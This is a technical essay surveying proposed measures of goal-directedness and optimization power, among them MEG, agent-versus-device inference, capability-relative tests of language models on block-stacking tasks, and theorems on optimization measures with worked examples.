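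Suppose the Go player values a win at 1 and believes that he wins 60% of the time if he plays and never if he resigns. Playing is then worth 0.6 to him. Resigning would also be worth 0.6 if it led to a win in every situation in which playing would have won, so the player intends to win. Ward and colleagues also require that no smaller set of guaranteed outcomes would be enough, which excludes side effects such as the car.

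This calculation uses the player's beliefs, which don't include Shin. If the player knew about Shin, and his side were bound to win whatever he did, he would not intend the win, because on this account nobody intends an outcome that is the same under every available policy. He would have to be playing for some other reason, such as fun. On the same account, Alice intends to create paintings because she believes the button creates them.

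Since beliefs are hard to observe, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, which involves guaranteeing the outcome and checking whether the system's behaviour changes. They apply it to AI systems trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right end of each level. A system trained on such levels repeatedly reaches the coin. But when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, it still runs to the end of the level, so it wasn't aiming at the coin. A system trained with coins in many places changes its route in the same test.

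Guaranteeing an outcome can also give a system new information, which makes the behavioural test less reliable. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, it translated them. When the request added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Under the test, this change implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives, but it is at least as likely that the added sentence made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about.

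Changes in behaviour can reveal beliefs as well as aims. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) simulate a doctor who treats patients with two diseases that the experimenter can't observe directly. By changing how common the diseases are and watching how the treatments change, the experimenter can work out how likely each combination of diseases is and whether one disease causes the other. The method recovers the causal structure quite accurately even when the doctor sometimes chooses the worse treatment. It might help with agents like Alice, whose beliefs we need to know, but it relies on the agent adapting well to each change. If her deceivers altered the button without telling her, she would keep pressing it, and on this evidence alone she would seem no more like an agent than the lid does.

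Some machines have no outputs, so there is no action whose effects an experimenter could change. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) finds that such a machine can still have a consistent interpretation as an agent that influences hidden states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state of its surroundings. The machine has no impact on its actual surroundings, and its "actions" exist only within the interpretation. Whether it has an aim therefore depends on what makes such an interpretation a good one.

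## Is acting as if one had a goal the same as achieving it?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that it makes sense to interpret a system as having a goal if doing so helps predict what it will do. We can treat a chess computer as wanting to win because this lets us anticipate its moves, whatever goes on inside it. Several researchers have turned this idea into a score. Such scores depend mainly on how a system chooses, so a system can score highly while achieving almost nothing, or achieve a great deal with a low score.

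### Predicting a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. In the paper's main example, a mouse in the middle of a grid sees some cheese, which is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and then moves left or right. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 otherwise.

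To predict what a cheese-seeking mouse will do, we need to know how good it is at getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues don't want to assume that it is perfect, since a clumsy mouse can want cheese too. They therefore build a separate model for each average utility that a mouse could reach. Each model is the most random policy that still reaches that utility, so it assumes nothing else about the mouse. For a single decision, every model has the same form:

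P(move) = exp(β × expected utility of the move) ÷ the sum of exp(β × expected utility) over all possible moves

The number β, called the rationality parameter, sets how strongly the model favours better moves. At β = 0 the model mouse moves at random. At β = 0.69 it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, and as β grows without limit it always does. MEG uses whichever β predicts the real mouse best:

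MEG = the maximum over β of the average of Σ [log₂ P(decision) − log₂(1 ÷ number of options)]

The sum is over all the system's decisions, and the average is over the situations it meets and the actions it takes in them. The paper uses natural logarithms, but using base 2 instead would give the result in bits.

Suppose a mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best model has β = 0.69, and the average log₂ probability it gives to the mouse's moves is −0.72. A random guess gets −1, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 1 bit. A mouse that always goes right, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 because knowing where the cheese is doesn't help us predict its moves, even though we can predict them perfectly.

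MacDermott and colleagues prove three main properties of the score. Multiplying all utilities by a nonzero constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the score unchanged. The score is between 0 and the sum of log₂(number of options) over all decisions. A system that chooses uniformly at random scores 0, and one that follows a uniquely optimal policy gets the maximum. Finally, a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect.

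The constant can also be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from cheese also scores 1 bit. Alice, who destroys paintings because she believes her button creates them, would score as highly for paintings as someone who creates them. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that gives a negative score to a system that does worse than chance. Alice's score would then be negative, but it still wouldn't show that she loves paintings, because the model uses the button's real effects and not her beliefs.

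An analyst who has only a record of past moves can average over the record instead. This average is an unbiased estimate of MEG only if β is fixed in advance, though MacDermott and colleagues call it unbiased. Fitting β to the same record makes the estimate too high. For example, a record of one move always scores 1 bit, even if the mouse chose by tossing a coin, because an extreme value of β predicts that move perfectly.

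### Two buttons and twenty questions

Suppose a machine has 2²⁰ possible outcomes, about a million, and picks one at random if nobody touches it. A woman can press one of two buttons. The green button always produces the best outcome, while the red one lets the machine pick at random. She always presses green.

The best outcome had a 1 in 2²⁰ chance without her, so she scores 20 bits on the improbability measure. Her MEG score is 1 bit, the maximum for one decision with two options (log₂ 2), because green is the only optimal choice. The machine does nearly all of the searching for the best outcome, and MEG doesn't count that toward her score.

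The gap between the two measures depends on the baseline. If the baseline is someone pressing a button at random, the best outcome has a probability of just over one half, and the improbability measure also gives about 1 bit. If the machine instead has 2²⁰ buttons, one for each outcome, both measures give 20 bits for finding the right button.

Now suppose the woman answers twenty yes-or-no questions before entering a lottery. Her chance of winning is 50% if all her answers are wrong, and each correct answer adds 0.1 percentage points. She gets every question right, which gives her a 52% chance, while someone answering at random would have 51% on average.

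If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, the highest expected utility she can reach is 0.52. Only one policy reaches it, so the model for that utility predicts all twenty answers with certainty. Each answer adds 1 bit to her MEG score, for the maximum of 20 bits. Getting only 80% of the questions right would score about 5.6 bits. But her perfect answers raise her expected utility by only 0.01 over random answers. If improbability is measured against random answers, a win counts as 0.97 bits, and her better chance of winning raises her average score on that measure by about 0.01 bits.

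MEG would still be 20 bits if each correct answer added only a billionth of a percentage point, but it would drop to 0 if the answers had no effect at all. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, which makes this jump less strange than it would be in a measure of influence. Someone who answers at random gets all twenty questions right about once in a million attempts, whereas someone who presses a button at random picks green half the time. The answers are therefore much better evidence of a goal than the button press, although they achieve far less.

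MEG also tends to increase with the number of decisions. If the woman uses the two-button machine twenty times and always presses green, she scores 20 bits in total, though she is no better at choosing than before. One could divide each score by its maximum to compare tasks of different lengths, but the woman would then get 1 for both the single button press and the twenty answers.

### Agents, devices and short programs

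MEG compares a goal only with random guessing, so it doesn't rule out a simpler mechanical explanation. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the two kinds of explanation directly. A "device" responds to its immediate situation by a fixed rule, apart from occasional errors, while an "agent" usually takes the best action for some goal. The method gives each hypothesis a prior probability of one half and updates on the system's behaviour. The paper tests it on a triangle moving around a grid, with four coloured balloons as possible goals. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than a hundred million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 940 to one. In another run, it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the odds in favour of an agent were nearly 100,000 to one. This less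 efficient route was stronger evidence of a goal because it was longer and harder for a simple rule to explain.

By their formulas, if winning is the only candidate goal, a single press of the green button leaves the odds in favour of an agent at one to one. The twenty answers also leave the odds there if the questions all look alike and the answer is always "yes", because a device that always answers "yes" explains them as well as an agent would. If the questions all look different, the odds in favour of an agent are about 50,000 to one. MEG gives 20 bits in both cases.

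Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, compares the length of a goal's description with the length of the programs that could achieve it. On her definition, a policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g bits if, for some goal and some beliefs about the environment, every program that does at least as well as the policy satisfies

length of program ≥ length of goal + cost of beliefs + g

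The number of bits counted for the beliefs is the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between a universal prior and those beliefs. Suppose describing a goal takes 1,000 bits and the beliefs add 500. If the shortest program that does as well as the policy has 5,000 bits, g is 5,000 − 1,000 − 500 = 3,500. With a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, g is essentially the improbability measure applied to programs instead of outcomes, with a universal prior as the baseline. The definition isn't much use for the button and the questions, because very short programs can handle both, and changing the programming language could alter the result by more than 20 bits.

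### Having an ability and using it

MEG also depends on how capable a system is. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might go toward the cheese only 60% of the time, however much it wants it, and it would score just 0.03 bits. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate using an ability from having it. Their score compares a system's actual result with the best result its abilities allow:

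goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

If 60% is the best this mouse can do, it gets the full score of 1. The woman also scores 1, both for pressing the green button and for answering the twenty questions. The score doesn't measure how much a system achieves or how much evidence there is that it has a goal.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models worked with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In some tasks they had to measure the blocks, and each measurement had a typical error of 10%, but they could repeat it as often as they liked. There were four main tasks:

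- **Information gathering:** measure the blocks and build the highest possible tower from two of them.
- **Cognitive effort:** divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower tower is as high as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** do the same, but also build the towers, with a 20% chance that any action is replaced by a random one and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
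- **Combined task:** do all this without knowing the heights in advance.

To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested each part of a task separately. For the first task, they asked the model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts in which the model made errors of this size and built its tower from the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose two randomly chosen blocks would give a tower of 15 cm on average, and two models both build towers of 16 cm. If the first model measured accurately enough in the separate test to reach 17 cm, it scores 0.5. If the second could only have reached 16 cm, it scores 1. The first model scores lower because it isn't using all of its ability.

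Each model did 30 runs of every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks. No model clearly reached full goal-directedness on the information-gathering or combined tasks, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but then built a poor pair of towers without remeasuring.

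Goal-directedness scores often differed from task performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high because they built as well as they had in the separate building test. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the other models on the full task, so they scored lower. The models' goal-directedness rankings were roughly the same on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly general trait.

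A model might instead do worse on a larger task simply because it has to process more text. To check this, Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to do the whole task on their own, so the length of the text doesn't fully explain the result. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

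The method assumes that models try harder on short tests than on long tasks. If a model is equally careless on both, the short tests will underestimate its ability and it could still score 1. The score also covers only the goal in the instructions. A model trained to keep its answers short may measure each block once because it is pursuing brevity instead.

### Choosing the candidate goals

All these measures need someone to specify which goals to consider and how to describe the system's situation. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends heavily on this choice. If the candidates include goals about the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions that policy takes. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of her research, discusses the same difficulty. MEG avoids it if the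 candidate goals concern only variables other than the actions. Kosoy's definition avoids it because a goal that rewards exactly one policy takes about as long to describe as the policy itself, which leaves g close to zero.

Leaving out the actions doesn't determine which of the remaining goals to use. MacDermott and colleagues studied an agent that has to reach a goal area on a windy 4-by-10 grid without falling off a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and calculated the optimal policy each time. MEG for the actual goal fell as the goal grew, since more policies did well at it. But when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves, MEG stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest part of the goal, so it seemed to be aiming only at those squares.

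*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In one example, there is no cheese in the grid, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as any other. The paper accepts that this mouse's MEG is 0 but objects that 0 is also the highest possible score there, which makes every mouse equally goal-directed. This objection seems weak, because a score of 0 bits only means that the mouse's moves provide no evidence that it wants cheese. In another example, the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. MEG is 0 there too if the goal is to reach the black hole, since every policy does equally well.

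Their point about how precisely to specify a goal is more serious. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If it would make the same moves in each case, no score based on those moves can distinguish the goals. Means and ends are hard to separate for a similar reason. Suppose a mouse's moves affect whether it gets cheese only through its position. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse must then score at least as high for some goal about its position as for getting cheese.

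*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that any measurement of agency depends on a "reference frame", which includes a boundary around the system and a rule for what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. The paper notes that any behaviour is consistent with a goal that values all outcomes equally. MEG handles this case well, because such a goal doesn't help predict behaviour and so scores 0. The paper's example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C is harder for MEG. If an analyst treats the thermostat's output as a choice among sixteen temperatures, MEG gives it the maximum of 4 bits for the goal of keeping the room at 20 °C.

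*Agents and Devices* contains an example of this dependence. In one run, the triangle set off toward one balloon but turned around and went to another. The agent hypothesis was overwhelmingly more likely if agents could change goals along the way, but the device hypothesis was overwhelmingly more likely if each agent had to keep one goal throughout.

But some frames can still be better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour, though they leave the details to future work. In this example, treating the triangle as an agent that can change goals predicts its path far better than either alternative. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in practice if researchers make their assumptions clear and use the measures in suitable settings.

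Another reply is to put the system in situations where the candidate goals would lead to different actions, as the causal tests of aim do. MEG covers only the situations a system normally meets. Two almost identical policies can therefore get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the situation could help distinguish a system's real goal from one that only happens to fit its usual behaviour.

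Researchers can also look for goals inside a system, but a goal may not be fully represented there or may be hard to detect. A mouse, for example, may reliably find cheese while looking only for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to work out from the raw weights which task each network had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. This is only limited evidence against looking for goals inside a system, since researchers could also examine what happens inside a network while it runs.

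*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with classifiers that test for information about the goal in a model's internal activity, before and after it reasons. The model coped well with changes that left a task equally difficult, and with tasks that required intermediate goals. But its behaviour changed when tasks were harder or contained irrelevant cues that resembled goals. A low score may therefore reflect a lack of ability if the task was hard, or merely distraction if it contained misleading cues.

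## Does scoring one outcome agree with scoring a distribution of outcomes?

The improbability measure scores an outcome after it has happened. People also want to score an action before they know how it will turn out, or a system whose results vary from one attempt to the next. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* extends the measure to these cases by averaging. If q(x) is the probability that an action produces outcome x, then

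score of the action = Σ q(x) × bits(x)

The bits for each outcome still come from the baseline. On the eight-slot wheel, slot 7 scores 3 bits and slot 4 scores 1 bit, so a throw with an even chance of landing in either scores 2 bits, the same as placing the ball in slot 6 for certain.

### Utilities that change while the bits stay the same

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* cites a discussion by Stuart Armstrong, who showed why this can't be right in general. When the slots have utilities from 0 to 7, the throw has an expected utility of 5.5, which is slightly worse than slot 6's utility of 6. If the utility of slot 7 rises to ten trillion, the throw's expected utility rises to about five trillion, and the throw is far better than slot 6. If the utility of slot 6 then rises to one less than ten trillion, slot 6 is far better than the throw. Both options score 2 bits in all three cases because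 the order of the slots doesn't change.

Armstrong also considers treating the score like an entropy, which measures uncertainty. The entropy of a mixture of two distinct states is the average entropy of the states plus the uncertainty about which one the system is in. For the even throw, that uncertainty would add 1 bit and bring the total to 3, the same as the score for slot 7. But an even chance of slot 7 or something worse can't be as good as a certain slot 7, so uncertainty shouldn't add to the score.

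In *Optimisation Measures* (2023), MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give a smaller example in which the average ranks two options in the wrong order. Its three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely under the baseline.

| Option | Expected utility | Average bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for certain | 3 | 0.585 |
| Even chance of 0 or 4 | 2 | 0.792 |

Two of the three outcomes are at least as good as 3, so the score for getting 3 is −log₂(2/3), or 0.585 bits. The score for getting 4 is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, and the score for getting 0 is zero, so the gamble averages 0.792 bits.

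Averaging bits goes wrong because it treats bits as if they were utilities. Raising utility from 0 to 3 adds 0.585 bits, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds 1 bit. Suppose somebody can choose between a guaranteed utility of 3 and a gamble that yields either 4 or 0. To maximize average bits, she should gamble whenever her chance of getting 4 is above 37%, but to maximize average utility, she should gamble only if it is above 75%.

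The average gets some comparisons right whatever the utilities are. For example, a 60% chance of 4 and a 40% chance of 3 is better than an even chance of each, and its average in bits is also higher. More generally, if one option is at least as likely as another to reach every level of the ordering, its average can't be lower. Averaging can go wrong only when the ordering isn't enough to determine which option is better. Here the sure 3 is more likely to yield at least 3, but the gamble is more likely to yield 4.

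When the utilities are known, *Measuring Optimization Power* suggests instead scoring an uncertain plan by how improbable it is that a plan drawn from some distribution over all possible plans would have at least as high an expected utility. Suppose a plan can be any mixture of the three outcomes, and all mixtures are equally likely. A quarter of the mixtures have an expected utility of at least 3, and two thirds have an expected utility of at least 2. The sure 3 therefore scores 2 bits and the even gamble scores 0.585 bits, which puts them in the right order.

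However, a plan that is certain to yield 4 now has an infinite score, because no other mixture is as good. Armstrong points out that if a plan's score were also the average of its outcomes' scores, a plan with a one in a billion chance of 4, and otherwise 0, would have an infinite score too, even though nearly every other plan is better. To use this measure, one has to give up averaging.

### Six requirements

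MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel then asked what properties a good measure must have for actions with uncertain outcomes. They write the score as a function OP(p, q, u) of the baseline p, the distribution q that the action produces, and the utility function u. In the table, r is the distribution produced by another action, and E_q[u] is the expected utility under q.

| Requirement | In words | In symbols |
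|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Tiny changes in probabilities or utilities don't make the score jump | OP is continuous in p, q and u |
| Invariance under positive scaling | Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing | OP(p, q, αu) = OP(p, q, u) for α > 0 |
| Invariance under translation | Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing | OP(p, q, u + β) = OP(p, q, u) |
| Zero for unchanged expected utility | An action that does as well as the baseline scores zero | OP(p, q, u) = 0 if E_q[u] = E_p[u] |
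| Strict monotonicity | Higher expected utility means a higher score | OP(p, q, u) > OP(p, r, u) if E_q[u] > E_r[u] |
| Convex-linearity | The score of a mixture is the average of the scores of its parts | OP(p, λq + (1−λ)r, u) = λOP(p, q, u) + (1−λ)OP(p, r, u) for λ from 0 to 1 |

The two invariances are required because only ratios of utility differences are meaningful. Convex-linearity preserves the analogy with information theory, in which the entropy of a random event is the average information in its possible outcomes. A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure be "interesting and not weird". It should lead to insights that are hard to get from utilities directly, and it shouldn't depend on irrelevant details.

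Their main theorem says that the six formal requirements leave only expected utility, measured from the baseline and in some choice of units. The proof starts from convex-linearity. If f(x) is the score of an action that is certain to produce x, then the score of any other action is an average of these:

OP(p, q, u) = Σ q(x) f(x)

A 75% chance of 4, with 0 otherwise, has the same expected utility as a sure 3, so strict monotonicity requires them to have the same score. If the gamble scored higher, a gamble with a slightly smaller chance of 4 would still score higher than the sure 3 despite its lower expected utility. If it scored lower, a gamble with a slightly larger chance of 4 would still score lower despite its higher expected utility. The same argument works for any three outcomes, so differences in f have the same ratios as differences in u. Therefore f(x) = a × u(x) + b, where a is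 positive.

An action that does as well as the baseline must score zero, which determines b and gives

OP(p, q, u) = a × (E_q[u] − E_p[u])

The number a may depend on the baseline and the utilities. Invariance requires it to halve when all utilities double, and to stay the same when they all rise by a constant. Any formula of this kind meets the six requirements if a varies continuously.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel divide the gain in expected utility by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. This gives the wrong sign if the outcome they subtract is the better of the two. Dividing by the gap between the best and worst outcomes avoids the problem. With utilities 0, 3 and 4, the baseline has an expected utility of 2.33, so the sure 3 scores 0.17 and the even gamble between 0 and 4 scores −0.08.

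The theorem also needs an exception for a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. As all utilities shrink toward zero, invariance under scaling keeps the score constant. But when they reach zero, every action does as well as the baseline and must score zero. The score therefore jumps to zero, which violates continuity. This exception matters little, because an optimizer has nothing to aim for when no outcome is better than another.

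The formal requirements are therefore compatible, but it seems impossible for a measure to meet them and also be interesting. Shannon took the logarithm of a probability and got a quantity with useful properties of its own. The theorem's formula only subtracts a constant from expected utility and changes the units, so it is hard to see what it adds to expected utility for a single task. For this reason, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel count the theorem as evidence against an information theory of optimization. They suggest that utility may already be the quantity they were looking for, because it measures optimization directly, whereas probability doesn't directly measure information. They also wonder whether the analogy with Shannon puts form over substance, and whether the search should start from a clear use for such a measure.

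### What each proposal gives up

Averaged bits satisfy both invariances and convex-linearity but fail the other three requirements. The gamble example shows that they violate strict monotonicity. They also give an unguided ball a positive score, although a system that does no better than the baseline should score zero. They are discontinuous at ties. If the utility of the middle outcome gradually rises from 3 to 4, the best outcome scores 1.585 bits until the two utilities are equal, and then its score drops to 0.585.

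*Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes a variant of the formula that uses utilities, measured from the worst outcome. The score is minus the logarithm of the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With utilities 0, 3 and 4, outcomes worth at least 3 contribute all of the expected utility, so a sure 3 scores 0 bits. Getting 4 scores −log₂(4/7), or 0.81 bits, so the even gamble averages 0.40. This variant also ranks the two options wrongly and fails the same three requirements.

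MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also object that adding a terrible outcome with zero probability can make this score arbitrarily low, but their formula doesn't behave this way. Adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 raises the score of a sure 3 from 0 to 0.58 bits. As that outcome gets worse, all the scores approach ordinary improbability scores, which don't depend on the sizes of the utilities. The objection is still partly right, because an outcome that can't occur shouldn't affect the score.

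John Wentworth gets bits from utilities differently, by giving each outcome a probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. For utilities 0, 3 and 4, the probabilities are 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25. A code designed for these probabilities takes 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits to describe the three outcomes. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as minimizing the average description length. The sure 3 takes 1.64 bits and the even gamble between 0 and 4 takes 2.64 on average, so they differ by one bit, the same as the difference in their expected utilities. If all utilities double, the difference becomes two bits, so this measure is not invariant under scaling. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reasonably concludes that these bits are just units of utility.

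Altair's *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) considers how fast expected utility changes over time. He wanted the score to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted a constant positive score to mean exponential growth, because he thought it natural for optimizers to get better at improving things. He tentatively proposed

score = rate of change of expected utility ÷ |expected utility|

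For a single action, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel turn this into the gain over the baseline divided by the size of the baseline's expected utility. The sure 3 then scores 0.29 and the even gamble −0.14. But adding 100 to every utility shrinks the score of the sure 3 to 0.0065, so the measure is not invariant under translation. Altair defends the measure by arguing that utility may have a natural zero, since an optimizer with no resources can't do anything. He admits that the absolute value in his formula seems ad hoc and that the formula breaks down when expected utility is zero. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) calls the attempt promising but inconclusive.

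| Measure | 3 for certain | Even chance of 0 or 4 | Requirements it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged bits | 0.585 | 0.792 | Continuity, zero for unchanged expected utility, strict monotonicity |
| Utility-weighted bits | 0 | 0.40 | The same three |
| Wentworth's bits, compared with the baseline | +0.67 | −0.33 | Invariance under scaling |
| Altair's 2012 measure, adapted | +0.29 | −0.14 | Invariance under translation |

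Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which is based on the smallest change to the baseline that would do at least as well, is not convex-linear. The score it gives an uncertain action can differ from the average of the scores of that action's possible outcomes. In the analogy with Shannon, it therefore has a counterpart to entropy but none to information. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel argue that it meets the five requirements other than convex-linearity.

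### Does optimization need utilities?

Altair's position has changed. In 2012 he worried about what a measure loses by ignoring the sizes of utilities, but his 2023 introductory *Draft* says that the ranking in his framework is "emphatically not a utility function".

In a discussion below *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair argues that agents need utilities, while optimization in general only has to move a state up an ordering. Suppose there are five states, A to E, from worst to best. One action gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and another gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. To choose between them, an agent needs to know how much better each state is than the others, not just their order. Neither natural selection nor gradient descent, which can find the square root of two by repeatedly moving downhill, involves such a choice, he says.

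If Altair is right, the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4 is much weaker, because someone who knows only that 4 is better than 3 and 3 is better than 0 has no reason to call the sure 3 better than the even gamble. One person who replied to Altair concedes that, on Altair's view, the flaw in Yudkowsky's definition may not be so serious.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* argues that orderings are too limited for most interesting cases, since we are nearly always uncertain about what a system will do. Suppose one agent has an even chance of reaching the best or the third-best state, and another has a 90% chance of reaching the second-best and a 10% chance of reaching the fourth-best. We can't tell from the ordering alone which agent optimizes more. If the second agent's chances were also even, the ordering would be enough, because the first agent would be at least as likely as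 the second to reach any given state or a better one.

One could use an outcome's bits as its value, but *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* points out that the best optimizer is then the one that maximizes expected reward. The baseline in effect supplies the utility function, which seems hard to justify because a different baseline would supply a different one. Suppose the possible outcomes are 0, 3 and 4. If the baseline makes them equally likely, a gamble between 4 and 0 gives more bits on average than a sure 3 when the chance of getting 4 is above 37%. If the baseline instead has probabilities of 80% for 0 and 10% each for 3 and 4, the threshold rises to 70%. The risk worth taking to get from 3 to 4 shouldn't depend on what would have happened without the action.

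Altair mostly avoids this problem because he works with deterministic systems, in which each starting state leads to only one final state. But an analyst may not know the starting state. The "counterfactual optimization" in his second *Draft* uses an average of bits, so it also gives a bit the same value everywhere in the ordering.

*Order-theoretic optimization*, a page from a research wiki, defends orderings on the grounds that a theorem that assumes less about a system applies to more systems. It concedes that an ordering can show whether a system is moving up the ordering, but not whether it is optimizing more strongly than another system. Comparing strength usually requires a probability distribution or a utility function. Altair's distinction is therefore more useful for defining optimization than for measuring it.

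A reader of *Optimisation Measures* raises a different objection to the requirements. Suppose somebody wants to maximize his income and can either take a menial job, which pays more, or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it. By strict monotonicity, taking the job is the stronger optimization, although getting away with the robbery may well be harder. The reader also rejects the rule that an action scores zero if it leaves expected utility unchanged, because an action can be difficult and still have no net benefit.

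One reply to this reader is that although optimization could be about how difficult a result is to achieve rather than how desirable it is, we may only want to give credit for useful optimization. If the robber neither enjoys robbery nor earns much from it, his skill isn't very impressive as a way of getting what he wants. Switching to the improbability measure wouldn't satisfy the reader either. If outcomes are ordered by income, that measure also gives the robbery fewer bits than the job, however rare successful robberies are. A measure of difficulty alone would have to ignore what the person wants, and it's not clear that it would still measure optimization.

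### What the theorem leaves open

For a given baseline and utility function, the theorem determines everything about the measure except its units. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes dividing the gain in expected utility by either the standard deviation of utility under the baseline or the greatest possible gain. The sure 3 scores 0.39 by the first method and 0.40 by the second, and the even gamble scores −0.20 by both. Any measure that meets all six requirements will place the sure 3 twice as far above zero as the gamble is below it.

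The choice of units matters more when comparing different tasks. If the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot scores 45 standard deviations for tidying it. If the chance was about 1 in 4 million, it scores 2,048. When the unit is the greatest possible gain, the score is 1 in both cases. So a score can be a rescaled expected utility and still reflect how improbable a result was. The standard deviation is zero if the baseline allows only one outcome, so a score in standard deviations meets the six requirements only for baselines under which utility varies. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel acknowledge that a more subtle choice of units might still lead to an interesting measure, and they call the theorem only "moderately strong evidence" that no such measure exists.

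Another commenter doubts that any scale could work for every task. Suppose two agents are identical except that one has an easy goal and the other an impossible one. It's unclear whether they should get the same score because they are equally capable, or different scores because only one succeeds. The six requirements don't help, since each concerns a single task.

*Optimisation Measures* suggests that future work should look at several acts of optimization together. One possible rule is that the total score for two successive actions should be the sum of their separate scores, with the second action scored against the distribution that the first produced. If the units changed with the baseline, the two scores would be in different units and wouldn't generally add up to the total. Adding this rule to the six requirements therefore excludes both of the commenter's proposals. Dividing by the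 gap between the best and worst outcomes would still be allowed, but including an impossible disaster in the list of outcomes would then make every score smaller.

Shannon also required the information in two independent events to be the sum of the information in each. Bits of improbability add in the same way in simple cases. If someone hits a 1 in 4 target (2 bits) in one task and a 1 in 8 target (3 bits) in an unrelated one, she has hit a 1 in 32 target overall, which is 5 bits.

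No measure that meets all six requirements can, in general, give scores that add up across independent tasks, as Shannon's bits do. Suppose the total utility is the sum of the utilities from two unrelated tasks. For the scores to add up, an action that affects only one task must get the same score for that task alone as for both tasks together, so the scores for both tasks must be in the same units as the total score. But if all the utilities in one task double, invariance under scaling halves the number a for that task and leaves it unchanged for the other, so the units no longer match.

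## Is moving further from the baseline the same as optimizing more?

An optimizer makes some outcomes more likely than they were under the baseline and others less likely. It is tempting to measure optimization by the size of this change, and the usual measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. If p is the baseline and q is the distribution of outcomes that a system produces, then

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) × log₂(q(x) ÷ p(x))

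Suppose the baseline is a fair coin, and someone biases it to land heads 80% of the time. Heads is now 1.6 times as likely as before (log₂ 1.6 = 0.68) and tails 0.4 times as likely (log₂ 0.4 = −1.32). The divergence is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32, or 0.28 bits. This is the average evidence that one toss of the biased coin gives against the coin being fair.

With the baseline first, D(p‖q) is 0.32 bits, the average evidence against the trick from one toss of a fair coin. The two orders can differ much more. If the tricked coin always lands heads, D(q‖p) is 1 bit but D(p‖q) is infinite, because a fair coin eventually lands tails, and a single tail rules out the trick.

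Neither order depends on what anybody wants. On the eight-slot wheel, a player who always gets the ball into the best slot and a player who always gets it into the worst have both moved 3 bits from the baseline.

### The least change that does as well

Scott Garrabrant's measure brings in preferences. It looks for the distribution closest to the baseline that has at least as high an expected utility as q, and counts only the distance to that one:

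score = the smallest D(p‖p′) over all p′ with E_p′[u] ≥ E_q[u]

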